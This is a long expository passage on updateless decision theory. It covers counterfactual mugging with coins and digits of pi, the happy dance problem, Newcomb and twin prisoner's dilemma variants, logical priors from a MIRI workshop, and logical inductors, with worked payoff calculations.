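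An agent can also stay unsure of what it will do by trembling, which means occasionally acting at random. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that switches to a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Every action then has a positive probability, and the agent can learn from experience what each leads to. But an unpredictable action may have different results from the same action done out of habit. Suppose someone applying to be a security guard is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A one-off random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but being the sort of person who steals would not, because the interviewer would notice.

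The same thing can happen in the mugging, where the stakes are $10 on heads and $100 on tails. Suppose that Omega knows what the agent usually does but can't foresee its trembles. If an agent that usually pays happens to refuse, Omega still gives it $100 on tails, so refusing appears to be worth $50 on average. If an agent that usually refuses happens to pay, Omega gives it nothing on tails, so paying appears to lose $5 on average.

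| What the agent usually does | Apparent value of paying | Apparent value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | $50 |
| Refuse | −$5 | $0 |

Refusing looks $5 better in both rows, so an agent trained on these trembles will learn to refuse and collect nothing. To learn the right values, $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, it would need trembles that happen before Omega predicts and that Omega can see but the agent can't. Trembles make the conditional probabilities exist, but whether they are useful depends on how the tremble is connected to the prediction.

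### The happy dance

Conditioning on a policy is also difficult because a policy covers what the agent would do in situations it never meets. Abram Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits its ideas mainly to his colleague Scott Garrabrant, shows that this causes trouble even in a problem with no logical uncertainty.

An agent may receive money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. No money is worth $0, money without a dance is worth $1,000, and money with a dance is worth $900. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money with a dance, and 0.1 to money without one. Dancing doesn't cause the agent to receive money, so it shouldn't dance.

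The obvious way to condition on the policy of dancing is to condition on the sentence "if I get the money, I dance", understood as in formal logic. This rules out only the case of money without a dance. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.9, so the chance of money with a dance rises to 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, and the policy appears to be worth $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out the case of money with a dance. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.6, so the chance of money is 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, and not dancing appears to be worth only $167. The agent dances because refusing to dance seems to make the money less likely.

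A second approach is to leave the chance of money at 0.5 and change only the chance of a dance given money, setting it to 1 or 0. This correctly values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $500. But it fails in the version of Transparent Newcomb (the two-box problem from the previous section) where Omega fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. In that version, the policy affects the chance of finding the money, which this approach holds fixed.

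No cleverer formula that used only these three probabilities could get both problems right. Suppose we call an agent a dancer if it would dance on seeing the money, whether or not it ever sees any. The three probabilities are compatible with very different worlds:

| | Money unrelated to policy | Omega favours dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a dancer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of money for a dancer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
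| Chance of money for a non-dancer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Money with a dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money without a dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of dancing | $450 | $720 |
| Value of not dancing | $500 | $200 |

The probabilities of what actually happens are the same in both columns, but the best policy differs. To choose correctly, the agent needs a belief about how the money depends on being a dancer, including in cases where no money appears and nobody dances.

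Demski adds this with what he calls an observation counterfactual, a statement about what the agent's code would do on a given input. "On seeing money, I would dance" can be true in a world without money. Conditioning on it removes worlds with and without money in equal proportion, unless Omega has linked the presence of money to whether the statement is true. This gives the right answer in both problems, but Demski admits that it isn't clear where the agent's beliefs about that link come from.

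A reader objected that an updateless agent would presumably never dance, so it shouldn't start out expecting to. Demski agreed that this was a serious issue, but found that a prior can match the agent's behaviour and still have the same fault. If the agent is almost certain that it will dance, conditioning on not dancing leaves almost no worlds with money. Dancing looks better, so the agent dances, and its prior turns out to be right. An agent that is almost certain it won't dance confirms its prior in the same way. The agent or its designer could pick the better of the two priors, but comparing priors takes more than conditioning within one. Demski concluded that updateless decision theory becomes simple and well defined only if we assume a basic "policy" object whose connections to everything else are known, and that this assumption leaves unexplained where such knowledge comes from.

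Unlike the five-and-ten problem, this difficulty counts against empirical updatelessness in particular. An updateful agent that has received the money only has to see that $1,000 is more than $900, while an updateless agent needs to know how its responses in one situation are connected with what happens in another. But this is knowledge about its own code, and it doesn't require imagining that arithmetic is different.

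### Writing the dependence in from outside

We can supply the missing connection ourselves by making the policy an input to the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this in software. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents that can't justify a single prior. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its worst result among them.

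One of their tests is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. A policy is a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts that the agent will take one box with probability

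q = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), since the agent gets the $10 whenever the prediction is favourable and the $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore changes the reward by 10 × (2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent followed the best policy in each case, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

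Aryal and colleagues write that the agent, given full information about the rewards, chooses correctly "for the correct reason". But they had built the table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy into the agent's model of the world, and they note that the agent had nothing to learn in this setting. The program passes the agent's policy to the environment as an input. The agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so the experiment tests whether it can score policies, not whether it can disregard an observation. The experiment shows that scoring a policy is easy once somebody has specified how the world depends on the policy.

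According to *Embedded Agency*, most of the difficulty lies in this specification. When we ask how different agents would do in a decision problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world in which we can replace that agent with another. We can do this because we are outside the problem, but the agent is inside it and can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent in its place.

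*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an experiment that would sometimes let us learn the dependence instead of stipulating it. The experimenter finds agents similar to us who face the same problem, gives each one a decision rule at random, and records how they fare. This is an ordinary randomised trial, except that it assigns policies instead of actions. The experimenter must choose from outside the system, so that the predictor can't foresee the assignment and respond to that instead.

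An updateless causal agent could use the results. It asks what would happen if something physically changed its decision rule, without conditioning on what it has seen. In a Transparent Newcomb problem with $1,000 and $1 million at stake and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million. This policy has an expected payoff of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. The paper attributes the improvement to updatelessness rather than to an unusual idea of causation, because the physical and logical graphs are the same here. Changing the physical result of compiling a program doesn't contradict any mathematics, since a compiler could malfunction.

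The same agent defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Its policy and its twin's come from the same source code, but a physical change to one doesn't affect the other. Being updateless doesn't help, because neither twin observes anything before choosing. To cooperate for causal reasons, the agent would have to imagine the source code compiling differently everywhere. The paper notes that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would happen in that case.

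### Intervening on the algorithm's output

Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalise this kind of supposition in two ways. They used a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if it alone defects, and 0 if it alone cooperates.

Their first attempt uses a graph in which a single node, for the output of the shared algorithm, determines what both twins do. The agent sets that node to "cooperate", then to "defect", and compares the payoffs, 2 and 1. This works if someone supplies the graph, but building it requires recognising the same algorithm in different physical systems, where it may be written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's output should affect the others when an opponent copies the agent only 80% of the time, or bases its decision on a rough model of the agent.

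Their second attempt uses no graph. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof in a standard system of arithmetic that some action leads to each one. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof for a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, so it cooperates. The proof itself identifies any copies of the agent.

Spurious proofs can make this method fail too. Suppose the agent uses it to find the best action for a different program. That program's options are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and it always outputs Low. Arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't output Med, so it can also prove "if the program outputs Med, the result is 3". If the search tries Med before High, it will select Med.

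Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that the method is safe when the agent analyses itself. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the agent doesn't take some action a. Then there would also be a proof that a leads to the best outcome on the list. Since the agent looks for the best outcome first, it would take either a, which contradicts the first proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or none of its actions can be ruled out by a proof in arithmetic, and all the proofs it finds are genuine. The agent in the five-and-ten problem lacked this protection because it didn't search in order of outcome.

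This method can handle the mugging. Let the world's program run the agent's code on the input "heads, please pay" and return the average over both sides of the coin, which is $45 if the code pays and $0 if it refuses. A short proof shows that paying leads to $45. The only false mathematical statement the agent might suppose is one about its own output. But the method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed. It also fails when arithmetic is too weak to provide the proofs, as may happen when other agents are searching for proofs about this one. And we had to put the coin's probabilities into the program by hand. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an agent that maximises expected utility more generally would again have to condition on events of probability zero.

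### Conditionals or interventions

Kollin (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that intervening on the output of an algorithm is the wrong approach. In functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses what its decision algorithm will output. Real agents can only approximate FDT, and two agents will probably do so with different algorithms, so changing the output of one doesn't change the output of the other. An agent that intervenes will therefore defect, while an agent that conditions on its own choice can still treat that choice as evidence about the other agent's.

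Suppose the two agents face Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs and make the same choice with probability r. An agent that conditions on its own choice values cooperating at 2r and defecting at r + 3 × (1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so it should cooperate when r is above 0.75. An agent that intervenes on its own approximation defects even when r is 0.99.

Kollin considers the reply that the two agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation, but the chance of this is too small to matter, because the smallest difference would break the connection. Another reply is that each agent could reason as though it partly controlled the ideal theory that both are approximating, but it is unclear whether that would be more than a pretence. Kollin also concedes that agents that start from different principles and grow more sophisticated might correlate too weakly for conditional reasoning to produce cooperation.

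The argument also applies to predictors. If Omega is a very good psychologist rather than an exact simulator, an agent that intervenes might take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and, by the same reasoning, refuse to pay in the mugging. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* is also sympathetic to conditioning and suggests that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It says the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. If Kollin is right, they also differ on a more ordinary problem.

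Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026) gives a more detailed account of interventions, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example. A driver can predict what the agent will do, and will take it out of the desert only if it will pay on reaching town. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Once in town, the agent knows it has been rescued and is tempted not to pay.

In ordinary causal reasoning, an agent can't have observed the effects of an action it hasn't taken yet. This changes when the graph includes logical links, because "I am in town" then depends on "my algorithm pays", and the agent has already seen that it is in town. Hebbar therefore separates two steps the agent may take: cutting the links from whatever determines its choice, and forgetting what it knows about anything that depends on its choice. Forgetting makes the agent pay without a prior commitment, whether or not it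 also cuts the links.

Forgetting these facts isn't enough to make the agent pay in the mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's choice. But Hebbar also has the agent never update on observations, for separate reasons involving how agents should count their own copies. This agent is updateless about the coin and has an account of "what if my algorithm chose otherwise?". It doesn't pay in the logical-coin mugging unless we separately add logical updatelessness, so at least in theory it has only the empirical half.

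Hebbar remains undecided about cutting the links. The main argument for cutting them is a blackmail problem in which the agent has a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't prevent death, but an agent that conditions will burn it because doing so would imply that it won't die soon. In the usual version, the agent learns of this connection from a trustworthy predictor's message. Hebbar finds it hard to see how an agent that never updates on observations could come to believe in the connection unless burning the money and surviving were really linked. So this objection to conditioning may be weaker for an empirically updateless agent than for an updateful one.

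The graph is the weaker part of the proposal. Hebbar begins with an intuitive guess at which logical facts cause which, then checks it against the agent's probabilities. For example, two facts with a common cause should become independent once the agent knows the cause. But an agent that already knows all the facts gives each one a probability of 0 or 1, and those probabilities can't show how the facts are connected. It would have to use the probabilities it had before it knew them. One suggestion is to take these from an earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs.

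The two halves of the theory come closest together here. An agent that rewinds to draw its graph returns to a state of ignorance about mathematics, as a logically updateless agent does. The rewinding agent does so only to find out what depends on its choice, and can then use everything it has computed when it acts. Hebbar also suggests avoiding rewinding by treating two facts as connected if their shortest proofs, or looser arguments for them, have parts in common, but had not yet checked whether the resulting graphs would match intuitions about logical causation.

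### Where the claim holds

Whether an agent can score policies in the mugging without logical counterfactuals depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which the story usually leaves open. If Omega inspects the agent's finished policy, as one might read a printed list of its responses, the prediction is a physical effect of the policy. An experimenter could assign policies at random before the inspection and find that paying is worth $45 on average and refusing $0. The agent can therefore score policies without logical counterfactuals in this setting, and even "what if my algorithm chose otherwise?" can be an ordinary causal question.

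Suppose instead that Omega takes the agent's source code and runs its own copy. The agent and the copy are now like the twins, and a physical change to the agent's policy doesn't affect the prediction. If the chance that Omega predicted payment is c, paying appears to be worth $50 × c − $5 and refusing $50 × c, so a causal agent refuses even though it is updateless. To value paying at $45 and refusing at $0, the agent must either condition on its policy, which brings back the difficulties with zero probabilities and unseen situations, or intervene on its algorithm. The formulas in the previous section and the infra-Bayesian experiment don't settle which it should do, because they assume the connection between policy and outcome is already known.

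None of these methods requires the agent to say what would follow if an unrelated digit of pi were different. If logical updatelessness is impossible because that question can't be answered, an agent can still score its policies for a coin toss. If instead there is no good answer to "what if my algorithm chose otherwise?", empirical updatelessness has a problem wherever copies and simulations matter, but so does an updateful agent that wants to cooperate with its twin.

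## The mugging with a digit of pi, and what it asks of an agent

An agent is logically updateless if it can compute that a digit of pi is even and still follow the policy that looked best when odd and even seemed equally likely. *Embedded Agency* describes the difficulty of combining Dai's theory, which is very Bayesian, with logical uncertainty, which is much less so. The standard test case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid $100 for an even digit.

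If the agent's prior gives each parity a probability of one half, paying is worth $4,950, just as with a coin. But an agent with a computer can check the digit before it answers, and it then knows the $10,000 was never possible.

### What Omega has to predict

With a coin, Omega can find out what the agent would do by running the agent's program on the input "tails". This is harder with a digit that the agent computes. Nesov considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Since the digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to pay the agent, which depends on whether the agent would have paid if the digit were even. If Omega runs the agent's program, the program will compute the digit, find that it is odd, and never reach the part that deals with even digits.

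Nesov's Omega therefore edits the agent's code. It finds the step that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces that step with the answer "no", and runs the altered program. The altered program is just a different program, so it involves no contradiction. Suppose an agent hands over $100 only when the digit is odd. A plain simulation would show it paying, but the altered program shows that it would refuse if the digit were even, so it gets nothing.

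A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit. Omega would then have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that even for pi there is no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's code does the surgery. An agent that had read Omega's code would want to rewrite itself into whatever the surgery rewards. If problems like this count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent. Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. A program may get all its information about a distant digit from a single procedure, while the fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything it does. The reply is fair for simple programs, but Nesov admits in the post that the relevant step might be hard to find, for example in deliberately obscure code.

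Another commenter noticed that the surgery gives the agent an ordinary reason to pay. When its calculation returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent is the altered copy inside Omega's test. It can still pay while believing that the digit could not have been different, because it doesn't know what the digit is.

Some versions of the problem need no surgery. Omega can find out what the agent would do if told that the digit is even just by running the agent's code on that input. A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) suggested returning to the card game in which Alice may show Bob a low card, and dealing the card with a pseudorandom number generator that neither of them can predict. Whether the card is high or low is then a mathematical fact, but Bob only has to reason about Alice's strategy. She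 still does better on average by never showing a low card. So the logical-coin mugging can't be dismissed just because Nesov's version requires Omega to do something strange.

### From binding to paying

In 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the forum, asked *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* His argument that they should starts from an agent that can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi:

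1. The agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each, and is willing to bet at those odds.
2. It has to write a successor program that will face the mugging with enough computing power to find the digit. The agent itself receives any winnings and bears any losses.
3. It has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should pay if Omega asks. A successor that pays amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent wants that bet, so it writes a successor that pays.
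4. A reflectively consistent agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing to be bound.
5. Therefore a reflectively consistent agent pays, even after it has computed that the digit is even.

Slepnev found the conclusion startling. The designer would have to give the agent a "logical prior" over mathematical statements, and the agent would have to follow it forever. It would keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even long after it had learned that 2 + 2 = 4.

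One could deny the first premise, since logical uncertainty doesn't exactly obey the usual rules of probability. But an agent that refuses to bet on distant digits at any odds will turn down many good bets. Most objections in the discussion were to the fourth premise. One commenter argued that an agent that sees a coin land learns only where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas an agent that computes a digit learns which worlds the collection contains. The commenter concluded that the second agent should re-evaluate its whole strategy, and leaned towards refusing to pay. This explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't challenge the third premise. An agent that doesn't know the digit still writes a successor that pays, and an agent that would refuse still has a reason to replace itself.

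Another commenter thought the problem was badly defined. An agent that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd, so there seems to be no answer to what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in formal logic, so one suggestion in the discussion was that Omega should go by whichever has the much shorter proof. This rule works only if computing the digit is harder than predicting the agent's behaviour.

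Slepnev's argument grew out of a puzzle by Dai, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that cares only about paperclips learns from Omega that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and confirms it. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given the agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given an agent that cares only about staples control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximizer now arrives and asks for control. It points out that before either of them knew the digit, the paperclip maximizer would have agreed that whichever of them got control would hand it to the other. The deal would have raised the expected number of paperclips from half of 10¹⁰ to half of 10²⁰.

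One participant in the discussion argued that the paperclip maximizer should keep control, since both agents can compute the digit and should use that shared knowledge when they coordinate, and the staple maximizer has nothing to offer. Someone then asked what the paperclip maximizer should do if, before it could compute the digit, Omega offered to replace it with an agent that would hand over control. Accepting seems right, and it is hard to name a sensible theory under which it would refuse. The participant changed sides more than once and ended up not knowing what the right decision was or how to think about it.

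Dai also gave a more practical case, in which two people are building an AI together. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, before they know how well the AI can achieve either person's goals, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. If the staple maximizer is right, the AI should then set the weights as if it knew only what the two people know now.

### How much arithmetic to set aside

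Dai himself worried about where the staple maximizer's argument would stop. He asked what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent facing a coin flip only has to set aside how the coin fell, but each mathematical fact it knows bears on others, so there is no obvious place to stop setting them aside.

The discussion under Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* used the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. The agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the problem and acts at random. This raises the question of how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use.

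We can put numbers on this. Suppose Omega picks a number with 100 digits, asks for $100 if it isn't prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it were. If the agent gives the number a probability p of being prime, the policy of paying is worth $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/101. About one in 230 numbers of that length is prime, and each small divisor that the agent rules out raises the chance:

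| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Worth of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length | About 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | About 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is odd and not a multiple of 3 | About 1 in 77 | +$31 |
| A full test, which shows that it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

The agent should pay in the third row and refuse in the other three. Each row is a reasonable state of partial knowledge, and updatelessness does not determine which one should be the prior.

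At the other extreme, Omega might say that it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided the agent would give it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3. One commenter first suggested that the agent should ignore its own uncertainty about primes and consider how Omega chose this fact. The reply was that reflective consistency depends on the agent's own prior. An agent shouldn't give up $10 for $1 million in a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought that world likely. The commenter then favored refusing, at least unless Omega's simulation involves dramatic editing of the agent's mind.

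But how Omega chooses the statement still matters, as the same commenter showed with an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises to pay only if they are true. An agent may be unsure about every one of these statements, and it will still lose $100 each time it pays. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to facing this kind of Omega, and otherwise expects one that is equally likely to pick true and false statements. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − s) − $100 × s, so the agent should pay unless s is above about 0.98. It might even pay when the statement is "P and not P", if it was sure that Omega had chosen the statement by a fair procedure and if paying was part of a policy that did well on average. An agent that considered only the absurd statement in front of it would never pay. The prior therefore has to cover both the mathematics and how Omega selects statements.

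### Logical priors

In September 2013, participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, tried to work out what a logical prior could be. They wanted an agent that would pay in the mugging with a digit of pi but would still compute the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it. An agent that ignored its own calculations would fail the second requirement, because it would guess the digit.

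*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over theories, including some whose inconsistency the designer hasn't yet discovered. For example, one theory could add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to the axioms of arithmetic, and another could add "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but finding out which takes a long computation.

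The group first tried to build such theories one axiom at a time, checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because a theory that passes the check may fail it whether we add a certain statement or its negation. Next they scored each theory by how many consistency checks it passed, and said that A counterfactually implies B if the best-scoring theory with both A and B scores as high as the best one with A. On this definition, the axioms of arithmetic counterfactually imply both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't, since we can add either statement to the axioms without contradiction.

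The approach that worked generates random proofs, with a probability that depends on their length, and throws out the invalid ones. To find the value of an action, the agent looks at the proofs that lead from "I take this action" to a statement about its payoff. The probability of a payoff is the share of these proofs that end in it. The agent does this in each theory and adds up the results, weighted by its prior for each theory. In the inconsistent theory, every possible payoff has a proof, but a proof that exploits the contradiction must include the calculation of the digit, which makes it long and therefore rare.

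An agent that chose its answers in this way would still take a straight bet without computing the digit, since both theories have the same weight. The group fixed this with an idea of Dai's, which is that the agent should choose a program to run instead of an answer to give. Suppose the straight bet is $100 at even odds:

| Situation | Program | Expected value by the logical prior |
|---|---|---|
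| Straight bet | Bet on even | $0 |
| Straight bet | Compute the digit and bet on the result | $100 |
| Mugging | Pay if asked | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Compute the digit and refuse if it is even | $0 |

The agent computes the digit when its prior implies that knowing the answer will help, and it pays Omega regardless of what the computation would show. The group wanted this behaviour, but it requires what the notes call a suitable prior. Somebody still has to decide which false theories to include and how much weight to give them, so the question about prime numbers becomes one about the designer's choice of theories.

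### A coin that is hard to compute

The workshop's approach relies on the difference between short and long proofs, which a commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* examined in a smaller model. The agent can find only short proofs. Omega can find medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely, and the agent has a short proof of this. The "coin" is a mathematical statement that only a long proof can settle. If it is true, Omega asks for $100. If it is false, Omega pays $10,000, provided it can find a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays".

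For each choice, the agent looks for short proofs of what would happen if the coin were true and if it were false. It adds the two payoffs and picks the choice with the highest total. A short proof shows that paying leads to −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, for a total of $9,900. This leaves open whether the agent could find a short proof that refusing leads to a higher total.

1. Refusing could lead to $10,000 only if there were a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays".
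2. But if the agent refuses, a medium proof can show this by simulating it.
3. Together, the two would make a medium proof that the coin is false.
4. Only a long proof can settle the coin, so this is impossible, and the agent pays.

The commenter saw a serious flaw in this apparent success. We know that the coin is hard to compute, but the agent doesn't. For all it can prove, there might be a medium proof that the coin is false. Omega could then prove "if the coin is true, the agent pays" about any agent, because a conditional with a false first half is always true, and so would reward even agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium proof leads to a contradiction, and it can't do so with short proofs. It therefore never learns that refusing leads to nothing, and pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

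The commenter took this to be the main problem with logical coins, since an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that it is hard. Another participant replied that an agent with probabilities could use experience or the assumptions behind cryptography to guess that a coin is hard. A short calculation supports the reply. Suppose the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be true or false, and assigns an independent probability e that Omega can settle it. Paying is worth $4,950 whatever e is. Refusing is worth $5,000 × e, because Omega rewards a refuser only when the coin is false and Omega can prove it. So the agent should pay unless e is above 0.99. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, as a logical inductor does, can make this comparison if those probabilities are any good, but an agent that reasons only by proof cannot.

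### Paying whichever way the digit falls

*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* changes the mugging so that Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if told the digit had the opposite parity. The prediction is well defined because Omega only has to work out what the agent's program does on each input.

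| Policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if even | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if odd | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that updates on the digit sees no point in paying, because its payment affects only what Omega would have given it in a case it now knows to be false. It reasons the same way on either input, so it never pays and never collects. The updateless agent always gets $9,900. The prior hardly matters here, since always paying beats never paying for odd digits and for even ones. (If the digit is even, paying only for odd digits would do slightly better still, but to choose that policy on purpose the agent would have to know the digit and also treat the false report differently from the true one.)

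The post argues from this example that an agent should also pay in the ordinary logical-coin mugging, because it is a mistake to consider only the case one is in. A commenter objected that someone could consistently pay here and refuse in the mugging, since here the policy is better even in the case they are actually in. The same commenter noted that an evidential agent can also collect the $9,900 without being updateless, if it takes what it does on one input as good evidence of what it would do on the other. The example refutes the idea that computing more before choosing can never hurt, but it doesn't show that an agent should give up money for the sake of an impossible world.

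### Agent Simulates Predictor

Computing more can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem, where a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. In the version called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. It does so, treats the contents of the opaque box as settled, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can foresee by general reasoning that an agent like this will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that took only the opaque box would have got $1 million.

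*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes the philosopher Gary Drescher on the problem and credits Slepnev with a formal model. It gives two cases in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. The agent starts its search with the best outcome, $1,001,000, and works down, as in Soares and Fallenstein's second method.

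In the first case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length. ZFC can prove that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. This equivalence holds because Peano arithmetic proves only truths and, since the agent's program always finishes, can prove what the agent does by tracing every step. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1 million. As long as ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the million.

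The second case swaps the two systems. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, while the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, so the agent can trace the predictor's whole search. If the predictor filled the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the predictor left it empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both leads to $1,000 and no proof of anything better, so it again takes both. The predictor finds a short ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

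One commenter pointed out that the agent in the second case has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be right. It is still worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1 million. The $0 proof is spurious, like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

The agent has observed nothing in either case. It learns the prediction by computing it, so being updateless about observations would not help. To get the million, it has to choose as though the prediction were still open and depended on its choice.

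### Who gets the gain

Demski proposed the distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness* to separate problems like Agent Simulates Predictor from the mugging. In what he calls an all-upside case, the agent that makes the decision gains by deciding updatelessly. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, it gets $1 million instead of $1,000. In a mixed-upside case, only other possible selves gain, and the agent that decides no longer believes in them. The agent in the mugging loses $100, and the claim that it did well depends entirely on its prior.

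The distinction cuts across the one between observations and computations:

| | Observed fact | Computed fact |
|---|---|---|
| All-upside | Omega asks for $100 on either side of a coin | Omega asks for $100 on either parity; Agent Simulates Predictor |
| Mixed-upside | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit of pi |

A reader objected that different possible selves gain in both kinds of case. In the mugging, the agent who pays exists whatever it does. In Agent Simulates Predictor, if an agent computes that the box is empty and then takes only that box, it would have made its own computation come out differently, so the self that saw an empty box would never have existed. The reply accepted this and explained the difference in terms of commitments. A commitment rules out some possible worlds, which is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases but a gamble in mixed-upside cases.

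That difference matters more for mathematics than for coins. A fair coin has an obvious prior, so the agent knows what gamble it is taking. For a digit of pi or a large number that might be prime, the real prior is unclear, so a choice that is good however the probabilities shift is much safer than one that depends on them. Demski thought it plausible that the two kinds of case need different mechanisms, with good general guarantees for all-upside cases and a messier compromise for the rest. Some theories already handle all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones, and he doubted that any natural theory would do the reverse.

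An agent might therefore succeed in Agent Simulates Predictor and still refuse to pay in the mugging with a digit of pi. Slepnev's argument would still apply, because an agent that expects that mugging tomorrow would rather be one that pays. But full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical uncertainty. One participant in the discussion of Demski's post told the defender of reflective consistency that, in that case, we would have to achieve reflective consistency another way or give it up.

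## Attempts to build an agent that is updateless about mathematics

An agent can follow the policy that looked best before it computed a digit of pi only if it had usable beliefs about the digit at that time. The 2013 workshop left the designer to choose those beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build a logical inductor, which has such beliefs about every statement in a formal language. Most later attempts at logical updatelessness start from logical inductors.

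### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor is an algorithm that works like a stock market. Each statement is a stock, and a share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is the probability the algorithm gives the statement that day, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process works through proofs and publishes theorems. Computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at the market prices.

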